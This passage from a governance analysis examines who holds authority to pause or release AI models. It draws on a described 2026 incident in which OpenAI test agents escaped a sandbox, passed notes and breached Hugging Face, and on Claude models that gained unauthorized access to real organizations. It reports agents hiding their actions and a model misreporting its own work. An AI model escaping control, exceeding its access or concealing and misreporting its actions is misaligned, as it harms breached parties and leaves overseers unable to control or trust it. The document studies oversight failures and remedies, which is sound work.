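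Naming someone to make the decision would not have been enough on 27 June. If the responders had taken their advice to a research director, she would probably have accepted it, because they knew more about the network than she did. Making a pause the default could have helped even if nobody understood the danger. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, adopted after the breach, does this for severe alerts that staff can't show to be false. Under that rule, the responders would have had to pause the run once they had established that their alert was real, without first working out what the agents were trying to do.

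A weakness of the rule is that it covers only the most severe alerts. Someone has to decide which alerts are severe, and in June that person might well have given a low rating to a network scan during a hacking test.

A pause in June might have achieved no more than the one in July if OpenAI had fixed one flaw and restarted, as it did in July. A pause would have helped only if someone had used it to find out what other teams had seen. Misunderstanding explains fairly well why each group let the agents continue, but not why the observations from May and June never reached the leaders handling the breach in July.

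### What outsiders have been able to check

METR's investigation did not establish who should have acted. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training, and they had no mandate to ask why the May team's observation led to no action or who approved the restart.

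The investigators took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says its report mentions every important redaction. These terms seem reasonable for a study of the agents. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that the review covered specific questions and was not a comprehensive search for root causes.

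*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN panel's brief, relied on METR's findings, other research and disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to the panel's summary. Its account of what engineers knew in May therefore probably comes from OpenAI too. The company was unusually open about its mistakes, but it had legal reasons to choose its words carefully. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published interviews with the people who saw the warnings.

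The board's Safety and Security Committee is overseeing OpenAI's investigation, but Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

Critics also disagree about what kind of failure this was. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel said the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity basics. It was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

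In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem. They worry that this draws attention away from corporate liability, a well-tested way to make companies more careful.

Their criticism is partly unfair, because the brief lists monitoring and response among the layers of protection that failed, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. They are right, though, that better training would fix only part of the problem. It might stop agents from trying to escape, but a company would still need someone to act when staff see an attempt.

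### The rules OpenAI promised afterwards

In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also planned to clarify who decides whether to isolate systems and notify outsiders. These promises closely match the gaps of June and July, especially the promise about restarts.

OpenAI is also building tools that would end a test automatically if paged staff don't respond quickly. At present, the agents can carry on if the person on call misses an alert.

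However, OpenAI described much of this as work in progress, and neither account names the person or office that can approve a restart. A rule that gives this power to "the responsible teams" would have the same problem as the email to eleven people, since each team could assume that another had checked.

The 11-day halt in September is some evidence that OpenAI now reacts faster when a model reaches the internet. In May, it seems to have let the runs continue after its staff noticed similar access. The reason may be the new rules, or it may be the embarrassment of the summer, which would have made anyone at OpenAI take such an alert seriously. The rules will matter more in a year or two, when the people on call may not remember the breach.

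### Unread records at Anthropic

Anthropic had a related problem. Its own test records contained evidence of security incidents, but apparently nobody had looked at it. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of these records. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

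Anthropic evidently could have found these incidents earlier, because it already had the records, but it searched them only after a competitor's failure prompted it to. A duty to report warning signs might have helped at OpenAI, where people saw the signs and let the work continue. It would have achieved nothing at Anthropic unless someone also had a duty to read the records, preferably within days of each test.

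### What happened to the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, so it was a natural place to send a warning about agents that hack. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its duties to other groups, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. The OECD page's summary is AI-generated and based on news coverage, so it is weaker evidence than the OECD's name suggests.

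The two accounts conflict, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right. OpenAI may have kept a team with that name while moving some of its work elsewhere, in which case each account would be partly true.

Even if OpenAI did dissolve the team, formal power over releases did not change, because neither the Safety Advisory Group's role nor the chief executive's depends on having a separate Preparedness team.

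The change could still affect who notices a problem and has to report it. Suppose one team runs the hacking tests, looks into odd results and writes to the Safety Advisory Group. If OpenAI splits that work among three groups, one might run the tests, another might write the reports, and the third might investigate odd results only when asked. Each group could do its job well and still fail to pass on an observation like the one in May.

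Spreading the work can also help, because specialists who sit with the researchers training a model may notice problems sooner than a separate team that receives the finished version. OpenAI would need to specify which group took over each duty and when.

The OECD summary doesn't identify the groups that took over. OpenAI was also losing people who might have known where to send a warning. Its then head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain. An engineer who noticed agents passing notes that month might first have had to find out who was still responsible for receiving such reports.

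## How assigned authority can fail

A person with clear authority to make a decision can still get it wrong. When two airliners collided on a runway at Tenerife in 1977, nobody doubted who was in charge of the one taking off, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the captain did not listen to his co-pilot. An AI company with an equally clear chain of command could receive a warning and still release a dangerous model.

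### How often each approval rule goes wrong

Reviewers can approve a dangerous model or reject an acceptable one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) studies how combining several people's judgements affects these two kinds of mistake. Its examples are investment projects, but the same arithmetic applies to model releases. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, both reviewers must approve a project, while in a polyarchy either reviewer can approve it alone.

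In this hypothetical example, each reviewer wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models and wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable ones. The real rates would be hard to measure, because a company rarely finds out whether a model it rejected would have been safe.

With one approver, the company's error rates are the same as the reviewer's, 20% and 10%.

Two reviewers who judge independently might each approve 20% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones. If both must approve a release, the company releases 4% of dangerous models (20% × 20%). But it also blocks 19% of acceptable ones, because both reviewers approve only 81% (90% × 90%).

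If either approval is enough, the company stops a dangerous model only when both reviewers catch it. They do so 80% × 80% = 64% of the time, so the company releases 36% of dangerous models. It blocks an acceptable model only when both reviewers reject it, which happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time.

A second required approval helps much less if the second reviewer tends to agree with the first. Suppose each reviewer, judging independently, would approve 20% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones, but the second copies the first's answer half the time. When the first reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous model, the second also approves it 50% + (50% × 20%) = 60% of the time. The company therefore releases 20% × 60% = 12% of dangerous models, three times as many as with two independent reviewers. It approves 90% × (50% + 50% × 90%) = 85.5% of acceptable models and blocks the other 14.5%.

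A company might have a single adviser and an executive who overrides a quarter of the adviser's objections. Suppose the adviser misses 20% of dangerous models and objects to the other 80%. Overriding a quarter of those objections releases another 20%, so the company releases 40% of dangerous models. If the adviser also objects to 10% of acceptable models, the executive lets a quarter of those through and the company blocks 7.5% of acceptable models.

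| Rule | Dangerous models released | Acceptable models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 10% |
| Two independent approvals required | 4% | 19% |
| Either of two approvals is enough | 36% | 1% |
| Two approvals required, but the second reviewer copies half the time | 12% | 14.5% |
| One adviser, with a quarter of objections overridden | 40% | 7.5% |
| Two of three independent reviewers must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |

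The override figures assume that the executive picks objections to override at random, but a good executive would choose better. If she overrode half of the mistaken objections but only one in twenty of the sound ones, the rates would be 24% and 5%. Overrides can therefore improve decisions if the executive can tell sound objections from mistaken ones, but otherwise they mostly undo the review. She might be able to tell them apart if, for example, she knows about a safeguard that the reviewers haven't seen.

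The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Out of 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, a single approver would release 20 dangerous ones and block 90 acceptable ones. Two required approvals would release 4 and block 171. The second approval stops 16 more dangerous models but blocks 81 more acceptable ones, or about five for each dangerous one stopped. It is worth requiring if releasing a dangerous model does more than about five times as much harm as blocking an acceptable one. That is easily true of a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, especially since blocking a model often only delays it, but it may not be true of a small update to a writing assistant.

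Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to groups of any size. If two of three reviewers must approve, the chance of releasing a dangerous model is (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) + 0.2³ = 10.4%, and the company blocks 2.8% of acceptable models. Both rates are lower than a single approver's. Requiring four approvals out of five reduces the chance of releasing a dangerous model to 0.7%, but the company then blocks 8.1% of acceptable models. If reviews cost nothing, an organization could reach almost perfect decisions by adding reviewers.

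But these results depend on the reviewers making their mistakes independently, and five people who read the same report probably don't. If the tests behind the report missed a dangerous ability, all five are likely to miss it too.

Reviewers may also become less careful when someone else will check their work. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers who set their own standards are less strict when a project needs both approvals than when either reviewer can approve it alone. If each reviewer relaxed enough to approve 45% of dangerous models, requiring both approvals would still release about 20% of them, no better than one careful reviewer. Relaxing can be sensible, though, because the reviewers also reject fewer good projects.

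A second reviewer's veto works as well as a required approval only if she always responds. If she fails to respond to one release in ten, the company releases 3.6% of dangerous models when it needs her approval and 5.6% when she can only veto.

### When the decider chooses the reviewers

At OpenAI, the leadership that receives the Safety Advisory Group's advice also appoints its members. Even a chief executive who isn't looking for people who will always agree with him may choose people whose judgement he trusts, and they are likely to share his views about which risks matter. Their approval is then weaker evidence than he thinks, as with the reviewer who copies half the time.

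Reviewers who could lose their jobs have another reason to agree. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They cite Enron, which paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions while the firm approved its accounts, and Boeing, which the regulator allowed to check its own 737 MAX aircraft before two crashes killed 346 people. Both disasters had other causes, but in each case the checker depended on the company or was part of it. NASA tries to avoid this by having a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software that could endanger astronauts.

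Employees who raise concerns without formal power are even more exposed. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter in October 2026 about safety researchers it had fired. They asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight existed. The letter doesn't establish why OpenAI fired the researchers, but a reviewer who sees colleagues dismissed for any reason may become more cautious about objecting.

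The quality of reviewers is also less predictable when one person appoints them. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when an organization centralizes the power to appoint them. An excellent chief executive may choose excellent reviewers whom a poor successor then replaces with poor ones. A company's good record under one chief executive is therefore limited evidence of how it will perform under the next.

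The main reply is that somebody has to appoint the reviewers, and the chief executive may know best who is competent. An independent reviewer who lacks competence can be worse than a capable one who sometimes copies. Under the invented figures, the company releases 12% of dangerous models if a capable second reviewer copies the first half the time. If the second reviewer were instead an independent outsider who knew so little that he approved 70% of dangerous models, the company would release 20% × 70% = 14%. A developer could avoid both problems by having the board choose from a list of qualified people, though the board would need to know enough to judge the list.

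### When using a power costs the holder the job

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used one of a board's strongest powers when they dismissed Altman. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and the company's chief scientist, had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Quartz (2026) reports that he testified to having gathered evidence of what he called a pattern of deception. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman as chief executive, testified that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times.

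Employees protested, and Altman returned to run the company after five days. Two of the independent directors who had dismissed him then resigned from the board, including Natasha McCauley, as Piedmont Exedra reports.

The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman but couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. If they had refused to reinstate him, they might have ended up in charge of a company with few employees. A head of safety who loses her job after vetoing a major launch is in a similar position, and her successor would know that using the veto might lead to the same result.

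Altman described the dismissal as an "incredible betrayal" that took him by surprise. According to Quartz, he testified that the directors gave little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming with them. Murati had also pressed them for a fuller explanation. Employees who didn't understand the decision had little reason to support it, so the directors might have kept more support if they had explained themselves better. Their experience suggests that a board with formal authority also needs to be able to defend a drastic decision quickly to the people it affects.

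The 2023 crisis is also only weak, indirect evidence that a halt to one release would fail. The directors were removing a chief executive, which affects everyone in the company, while delaying one model by two weeks affects the staff much less. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that nobody had pushed back when his committee asked for delays. The crisis is stronger evidence against relying on the board's power to dismiss a chief executive who ignores it.

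Protecting every veto holder from removal would also protect those who block good models for foolish reasons and ought to lose the job. The power to remove a veto holder is most dangerous when the executive she stopped also judges whether her reasons were foolish.

### When the decider rewrites the rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and reports on risk.

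Anthropic's reason was mostly competitive. If a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, they may take the lead, and the careful developer loses influence over how the technology develops. The company could also reasonably argue that a promise it no longer expected to keep would mislead the public. Changing the policy openly was better than leaving the pledge in place and ignoring it.

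The change still shows that a promise does little to bind a company that can amend it. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when executives have the strongest reason to change the pledge. They can change the rule instead of overriding the reviewers, who will then correctly report that the model complies.

The new condition also gives the company more discretion. Whether Anthropic has a "significant lead" depends on which abilities one compares and on what competitors have built but not released. If the head of research thinks the company is six months ahead and the head of product thinks it is two weeks, someone has to decide whose estimate counts. Under the old pledge, the main dispute would have been about the safeguards, which the company can at least test.

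Forbidding all changes would be a mistake, because companies write these rules before they know what future models can do, and a revision can make the rules stricter. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI promised to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, and its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. A company trying only to make its own work easier would be unlikely to accept that overhead. An amendment should be judged by whether the people the rule restrains can approve it alone, and whether it applies to a model they already want to release.

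### When nobody uses the power

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over Credit Suisse. It used many of them and expressed concerns about the bank for years. But it never used its strongest power, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that authorities must use the powers they hold. They also report that FINMA wanted stronger tools after the collapse, so hesitation may not have been the whole problem.

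An official with the power to stop a release may hesitate for ordinary reasons. Stopping it causes an immediate and visible loss, while nobody can prove that the disaster she prevented would have happened. Waiting another week may bring more evidence, but she can reason the same way the following week. A power that nobody has used also becomes harder to use, because the first use looks like an extreme step.

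Outsiders often can't tell whether someone with power over releases has used it. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter declined in November 2025 to say whether his committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The public therefore couldn't tell at the time whether the committee had used its power. Six months later he testified to two formal delays, but it isn't clear whether they came before or after the interview.

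A power can also work without anyone using it. If executives expect the committee to reject a model with weak safeguards, they may fix the safeguards before asking. Bank supervisors similarly settle most problems with questions and warnings, because banks know that an order could follow. But executives will take a warning seriously only if they believe the committee would act on it. Secrecy weakens this effect. OpenAI's senior leaders presumably knew about the two delays, but a manager deciding whether to cut a test short might not have.

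### Bottlenecks and scapegoats

One person can't properly review everything that leads to a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. If a safety officer had to approve 200 such decisions in a quarter and each took half a day, she would need 100 working days, but a quarter has only about 65.

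The person with the final say could skim the reports on each model, delegate most of them or let them pile up. If she skims, her approval becomes a formality. If she delegates, someone else makes the decision under her name. If the reports pile up and releases need her approval, models wait and managers start asking for exceptions. If she has only a veto, the models go out before she has read anything about them.

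OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly addresses emergencies. When a severe risk develops quickly, the company can ask its Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair then coordinates with leadership on an immediate response. This fast track works well if people rarely need it, but if the company treats every launch as urgent, reports will back up there instead.

Sharing the work among several people relieves the bottleneck but creates a communication problem. Sah and Stiglitz observe that people never pass on everything they know, so two people with a month each are not equivalent to one person who can do twice as much in a month. OpenAI ran into this problem in July 2026, when the leaders handling a breach didn't know about the message board that other staff had already found.

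The person named to make the decision may also become a scapegoat. She signs the approval, but other people may have set the launch date, cut testing from four weeks to one and refused to pay for better monitoring. If the model then causes a disaster, the company can dismiss her and keep the schedule and budget that made her mistake likely. The public may stop asking questions once it has someone to blame.

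The fuller decision record that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose is a good safeguard if investigators read all of it, but journalists and angry customers may read only the decision-maker's name. Rosenbacke and colleagues also admit that publishing who holds each power shows people where to apply pressure, so an investor who wants an early launch would know whom to lobby.

Fear of blame can also push the person deciding towards the option that is easiest to defend, which isn't always to delay the release. If a model passes every standard test and only one tester feels uneasy, an anxious executive may prefer to release it because she is less likely to be criticized later for following the test results.

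The scapegoat problem is smaller if the named person can also move the launch date and demand more testing. She would then have real control over the conditions in which she decides, so it would be fairer to hold her responsible for the result.

### The case for executive discretion

Some executives would say that these failures are a reason to avoid fixed rules and let experienced people use their judgement. This is a good argument because the evidence about a new model is often uncertain. A test score may be low because the model is harmless, or because the testers used poor tools. A person can investigate why a score looks odd, while a fixed cut-off applies regardless of the reason. OpenAI therefore bases its capability ratings on a "holistic judgment" that also considers how reliable the tests were.

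Executives can also use their discretion to hold back a model. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). No published threshold clearly required the delay. If a rule had let OpenAI hold back only models that failed a fixed test of hacking ability, it might have had to release one that misreported its own work.

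Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rules move discretion, rather than remove it, to the people who define the trigger, measure it and check whether a model has reached it. That discretion makes fixed rules less rigid than critics fear, but also less protective than supporters hope. Rules help mainly because they are set in advance. Someone who sets a passing mark in January doesn't yet know that it will block the model her company wants to sell in June.

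A rigid veto can also block safety fixes. For example, users might find a way to make a released model help with cyberattacks, and engineers might build a new version that refuses. The new version is also a release. If it needs two independent approvals, the invented figures give a 19% chance that the company wrongly blocks it, compared with 10% for one approver. Blocking it leaves the dangerous version in use. Requiring a second approval helps protect the public from new models but can delay urgent fixes, so the company may want one person to be able to approve such a fix or switch off a feature.

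The hardest argument to assess is that one company stopping alone may not make the world safer. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies and governments to "pace the frontier", and Altman agreed. Many researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, thought that slowing down required coordination among companies and governments, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). A company that pauses while its rivals continue could lose its place at the frontier, and it may also have commitments that are hard to escape. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, many of which run for years.

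Whether it helps for one company to stop on its own depends partly on the type of risk. If a criminal wants help with a cyberattack and one company withdraws its model, he can use a rival's. He would probably have chosen the model with the weakest safeguards, so withdrawing a safer one may achieve very little. Similar reasoning underlies OpenAI's rule that it may adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a comparably dangerous model.

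The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the company's own agents. If OpenAI had kept its hacking tests off in July, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face, whatever other developers were doing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one company's agents have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a rival's have a 5% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.9%. If the first company stops and the rival's risk stays the same, the total falls to 5%. Stopping would increase the total only if it pushed the rival's risk above 6.9%. That could happen if the rival hurried to take the first company's customers, or if the safer company lost its influence over industry standards. An executive who relies on this argument should have to explain why she expects so large an effect.

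She would also have to explain why it applies to the delay in question. A company could lose its position by giving up two years of research, but probably not by taking two weeks to fix a known flaw. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", nevertheless thought that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made it more viable for American developers to agree to slow down. Until there is such an agreement, each company can use the others' progress as a reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer to wait.

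## Proposals for giving every release decision an owner

A developer that can't persuade its rivals to slow down can still decide who within the company may stop a release, and make that public. Rosenbacke and colleagues base their plan on steps that one company can take alone, followed by stronger ones. Campos and colleagues focus on how a company divides the work among its managers, directors and auditors.

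### A register of decisions and a map of powers

In a decision register, staff record every important decision before anyone acts on it. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' version, an outside supervisor reads the full entries, and the public gets a summary of who decided, whether anyone objected and what happened. The supervisor keeps objectors' names confidential, so a junior employee can object without risking her career. The company may withhold sensitive details for a stated reason and period, but it can't hide that an entry exists.

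The register also covers decisions made long before a launch. If OpenAI had kept one in June 2026, it would have included the advice to let the hacking test continue and the name of the person responsible for that advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave each industry to define which decisions are important enough to record. Recording too many would overload staff with paperwork.

These proposals would also register AI agents, because an agent can keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Each agent would need an owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it.

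A governance map shows who holds each power over a release, who can override that person, and which body must hear about an override. An employee with a warning could look up where to send it. A company might publish a map that doesn't match practice, but the register would help expose this. If the map assigns a decision to the chief technology officer but the register keeps showing the head of product's name, either the map or the register is wrong.

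### An outside supervisor with the power to halt

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can examine a model but not stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give a similar team independent funding and the power to stop developers from starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. Participating developers would pay into a common fund, and none could dismiss the person who holds this power.

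The team would take a concern first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

The independent body is the weakest part of the design. It would have five to seven members, and no contributor could supply more than 20% of its funding. The authors say it would judge companies' answers about who holds control, but would not act as a regulator or inspect models. Yet they also want it to settle disputes at the top of the escalation path and to have the sole power to extend an emergency halt. Members who had not examined a model would struggle to decide whether to hold it back for another month. The body would need technical staff, or a different body would have to make these decisions.

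### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish two durations for each new generation of models. The first is the time from the start of training until the model was ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access took to finish a review whose contents it had defined beforehand.

Suppose building a model used to take ten months and checking it took two, but building now takes five months and checking takes six. If a company starts training the next model immediately, it will finish that model before anyone has finished checking the last one. The paper calls the unresolved questions that a company carries forward "review debt".

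Neither time measures safety, since a review's length doesn't show how good it is. The company would therefore publish a rule for what reviewers must finish before the next step. For example, it might promise not to start a training run until reviewers had explained every serious incident in the previous one. Because a company could make its figures look better by counting building time from a later date or narrowing the review, the supervisor would record both times under the proposal.

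### Publication, then a contract, then a law

A developer can publish its map, register, times and rule without anyone else's agreement. They show how the company makes decisions but not how its models work, so competitors gain little. Publishing them also does not force the company to slow down.

The power to halt comes second and is set out in a contract, because someone outside the company has to hold it. A developer that accepted this power could lose its position to rivals that did not. Under the proposal, the power would therefore take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, as with many treaties. This protects the first company to sign, but one reluctant developer could keep the power from ever taking effect.

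The paper acknowledges that a contract is also weakest when it is most needed. A developer facing an expensive halt could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. Investors, insurers and cloud providers could refuse to deal with unsupervised developers, but lasting control would need a law with licences, compulsory reporting and penalties.

The paper lists further limits. The supervisor would depend on the company for access and often for expertise. Large developers could afford oversight more easily than small ones. A person with the power to halt a system can't do so in time if the system acts faster than people can respond. The paper doesn't claim to have shown that its measures would work.

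### Managers, directors and auditors

Campos and colleagues propose giving each risk an individual owner within the company. A risk register records the owner, how large the risk is before and after safeguards, the test results, and the company's planned next steps. It follows each risk over time, unlike a decision register.

The company also sets its responses in advance. In one of the paper's invented examples, if a model scores 60% on a hacking test, the company must reach a stated level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If it can't, it must stop development until it can. The company does most of this work before the final training run, when no launch date is near.

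Someone must decide that 1% is acceptable. The authors would prefer regulators to decide, as in American aviation, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Until regulators act, the authors want each developer to publish its own figure and consult the public about it.

A board committee oversees the managers' decisions. Internal auditors may investigate any process. They report to that committee, so the managers they criticize don't control them. Auditors with this mandate might have opened the test records that nobody at Anthropic had read.

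The framework calls for clear rules on go/no-go decisions but leaves the company to write them. A company following it would still need to name an owner for the release itself, as would one that appointed risk owners like xAI's.

### Disputes with a deadline

A written escalation rule can keep a dispute from stalling. For example, a company might give the head of research two working days to answer an objection, the chief executive two more, and a board committee another three. The company holds the release throughout, and if someone doesn't answer in time, the objection moves up a level.

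This would also address OpenAI's concern that its advisers could block a release by never finishing their review, because they could delay it by at most seven working days before the committee had to rule. A reviewer who objected to everything would still take up a lot of time, so the rule might require evidence with each objection.

Publishing the reasons for an override makes it harder to ignore good advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues note a comparable arrangement in Sweden, where senior judges publish their opinion on a proposed law before parliament votes. The government may go ahead despite their objections, but everyone can see that it did. The published reasons have to answer the objection with something others can check, such as "our monitoring caught 95% of these requests in testing" rather than "we judged the safeguards sufficient."

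| Proposal | A failure it might have helped with | Can a company do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision register | The public never learned what advisers recommended on GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| Governance map | Google DeepMind's "and/or" left the approving council unclear | Yes |
| Supervisor who can halt | Embedded evaluators can report a danger but not stop a release | No, it needs a contract |
| Two published times | Staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks | Yes |
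| Internal audit | Anthropic's records of security incidents went unread | Yes |
| Escalation with deadlines | OpenAI's June warning didn't reach the leaders handling July's breach | Yes |

### What drug advisers show about advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a panel of outside experts to vote in public on whether to approve a drug. The agency's commissioner has "sole discretion" over what to do with the panel's advice, under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*. A new drug can't be sold without approval, so patients have to wait for it until the FDA acts.

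Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared 298 advisory committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA did. The agency's actions matched the votes 88% of the time. This suggests that advice can carry great weight without binding anyone, but the advisers may also have predicted what the FDA already planned, or the agency may have arranged the panel to get the answer it wanted.

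The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that its advisers had supported and a third of those they had opposed. When it approved a drug despite a negative vote, it typically did so about two years later, so new evidence may have justified the decision. But the agency usually didn't ask the advisers to review any new evidence. The closest parallel to a reviewer saying "not yet" to an AI model's release is the FDA's handling of two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib. The advisers voted to wait for clinical trial results, and the FDA approved both drugs before the results arrived.

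An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), found that when the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA was less willing to approve new products. Daval and colleagues point out that the study followed each drug for only a year after the advisers voted. A count of how often AI developers override their reviewers could mislead in the same way if a developer obeyed its reviewers for a month and then released the model unchanged.

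The FDA also consulted its advisers less, with meetings falling from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* reports that 55% of the new drugs approved in 2010 had gone to an advisory panel first, compared with 6% in 2021. The FDA has to explain in writing why it didn't refer a drug to a panel, but this requirement evidently didn't prevent the decline. An AI company required to publish its reasons might likewise come to treat them as routine paperwork.

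The FDA went against three of seven advisory committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% over the previous five years, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend.

Even a deadline doesn't guarantee a decision. In summer 2026 a panel voted 10–3 for a melanoma treatment, and the FDA's decision date then passed without word, according to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust*. People with melanoma were left waiting by default, which wasn't harmless for them.

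The comparison with AI is weak mainly because the FDA doesn't sell the drugs it reviews. At OpenAI, the person who receives the advice also runs the company that profits from the release, so there is no reason to expect him to follow it 88% of the time. The FDA's advisers also usually vote in public, which makes it obvious when the agency overrules them. And a drug stays the same after approval, while a developer may update a model every few weeks.

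### What bank supervisors show about graded powers

A bank supervisor can start with a question, move to a warning and then an order, and finally withdraw the bank's licence. The bank doesn't choose its supervisor, and the state or a levy funds the supervisor's work. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that supervisors use the milder measures a thousand times for every licence they withdraw. They give no data for this, so the figure is better read as an illustration than a measurement.

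Graded powers would have helped in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, when the US government went almost directly from asking Anthropic to fix the model to issuing an order that took it offline worldwide. The most severe power still has to be credible, as the case of Credit Suisse showed.

American banks began supervising one another before the law required it. In the nineteenth century, the New York clearing house inspected member banks when rumours about them circulated, published the results, and could suspend or expel a bank that did badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this as a precedent for starting with a contract. The precedent is useful, but banks had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because a panic at one could spread to the others. An AI developer, by contrast, might gain customers when a rival gets into trouble.

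Bank supervisors also have a much clearer idea of what to measure than their counterparts in AI would. A bank's capital ratio compares its own funds with the risks it has taken, and the supervisor steps in if the ratio falls too low. Nobody has an equally accepted measure of how dangerous an AI model is. National borders are a problem for both industries, but a model, unlike a closed bank, can keep operating if its weights have spread.

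### What Britain's senior managers show about naming people

After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain tried to stop top bankers from avoiding blame by pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, banks have had to keep a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and a map of how these fit together. If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalize the manager in charge of that area, but they must show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

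The case of the bank TSB resembles a model release. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly supervised the supplier responsible for the move.

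The regulator could identify Abarca because the bank had already assigned him the job. It judged how he had done that job, rather than punishing him simply because the system failed, which should give careful managers less reason to fear being punished for a bad outcome. But the fine came five years after the failure and did nothing to help customers at the time. One case also can't show whether the regime makes managers more careful or just better at keeping paperwork.

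AI developers could copy the written statements immediately. The penalties are harder to copy, because British regulators approve people for senior banking jobs and can ban them from the industry. No regulator has that power over the executives who release frontier models. AI companies also have fewer rules to follow, so a manager could approve a reckless release without breaking any rule that carries a penalty.

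### Whether the organization using a model should decide

Wang argues that an organization should have final authority over what a model does there, because the organization knows the circumstances and is responsible for the result. Suppose a hospital's AI agent is about to send a patient's file to an outside laboratory. The developer can't know whether the hospital has approved that laboratory, but the hospital can. Wang makes the same case for an agent that changes a company's payment system or grants a contractor temporary access.

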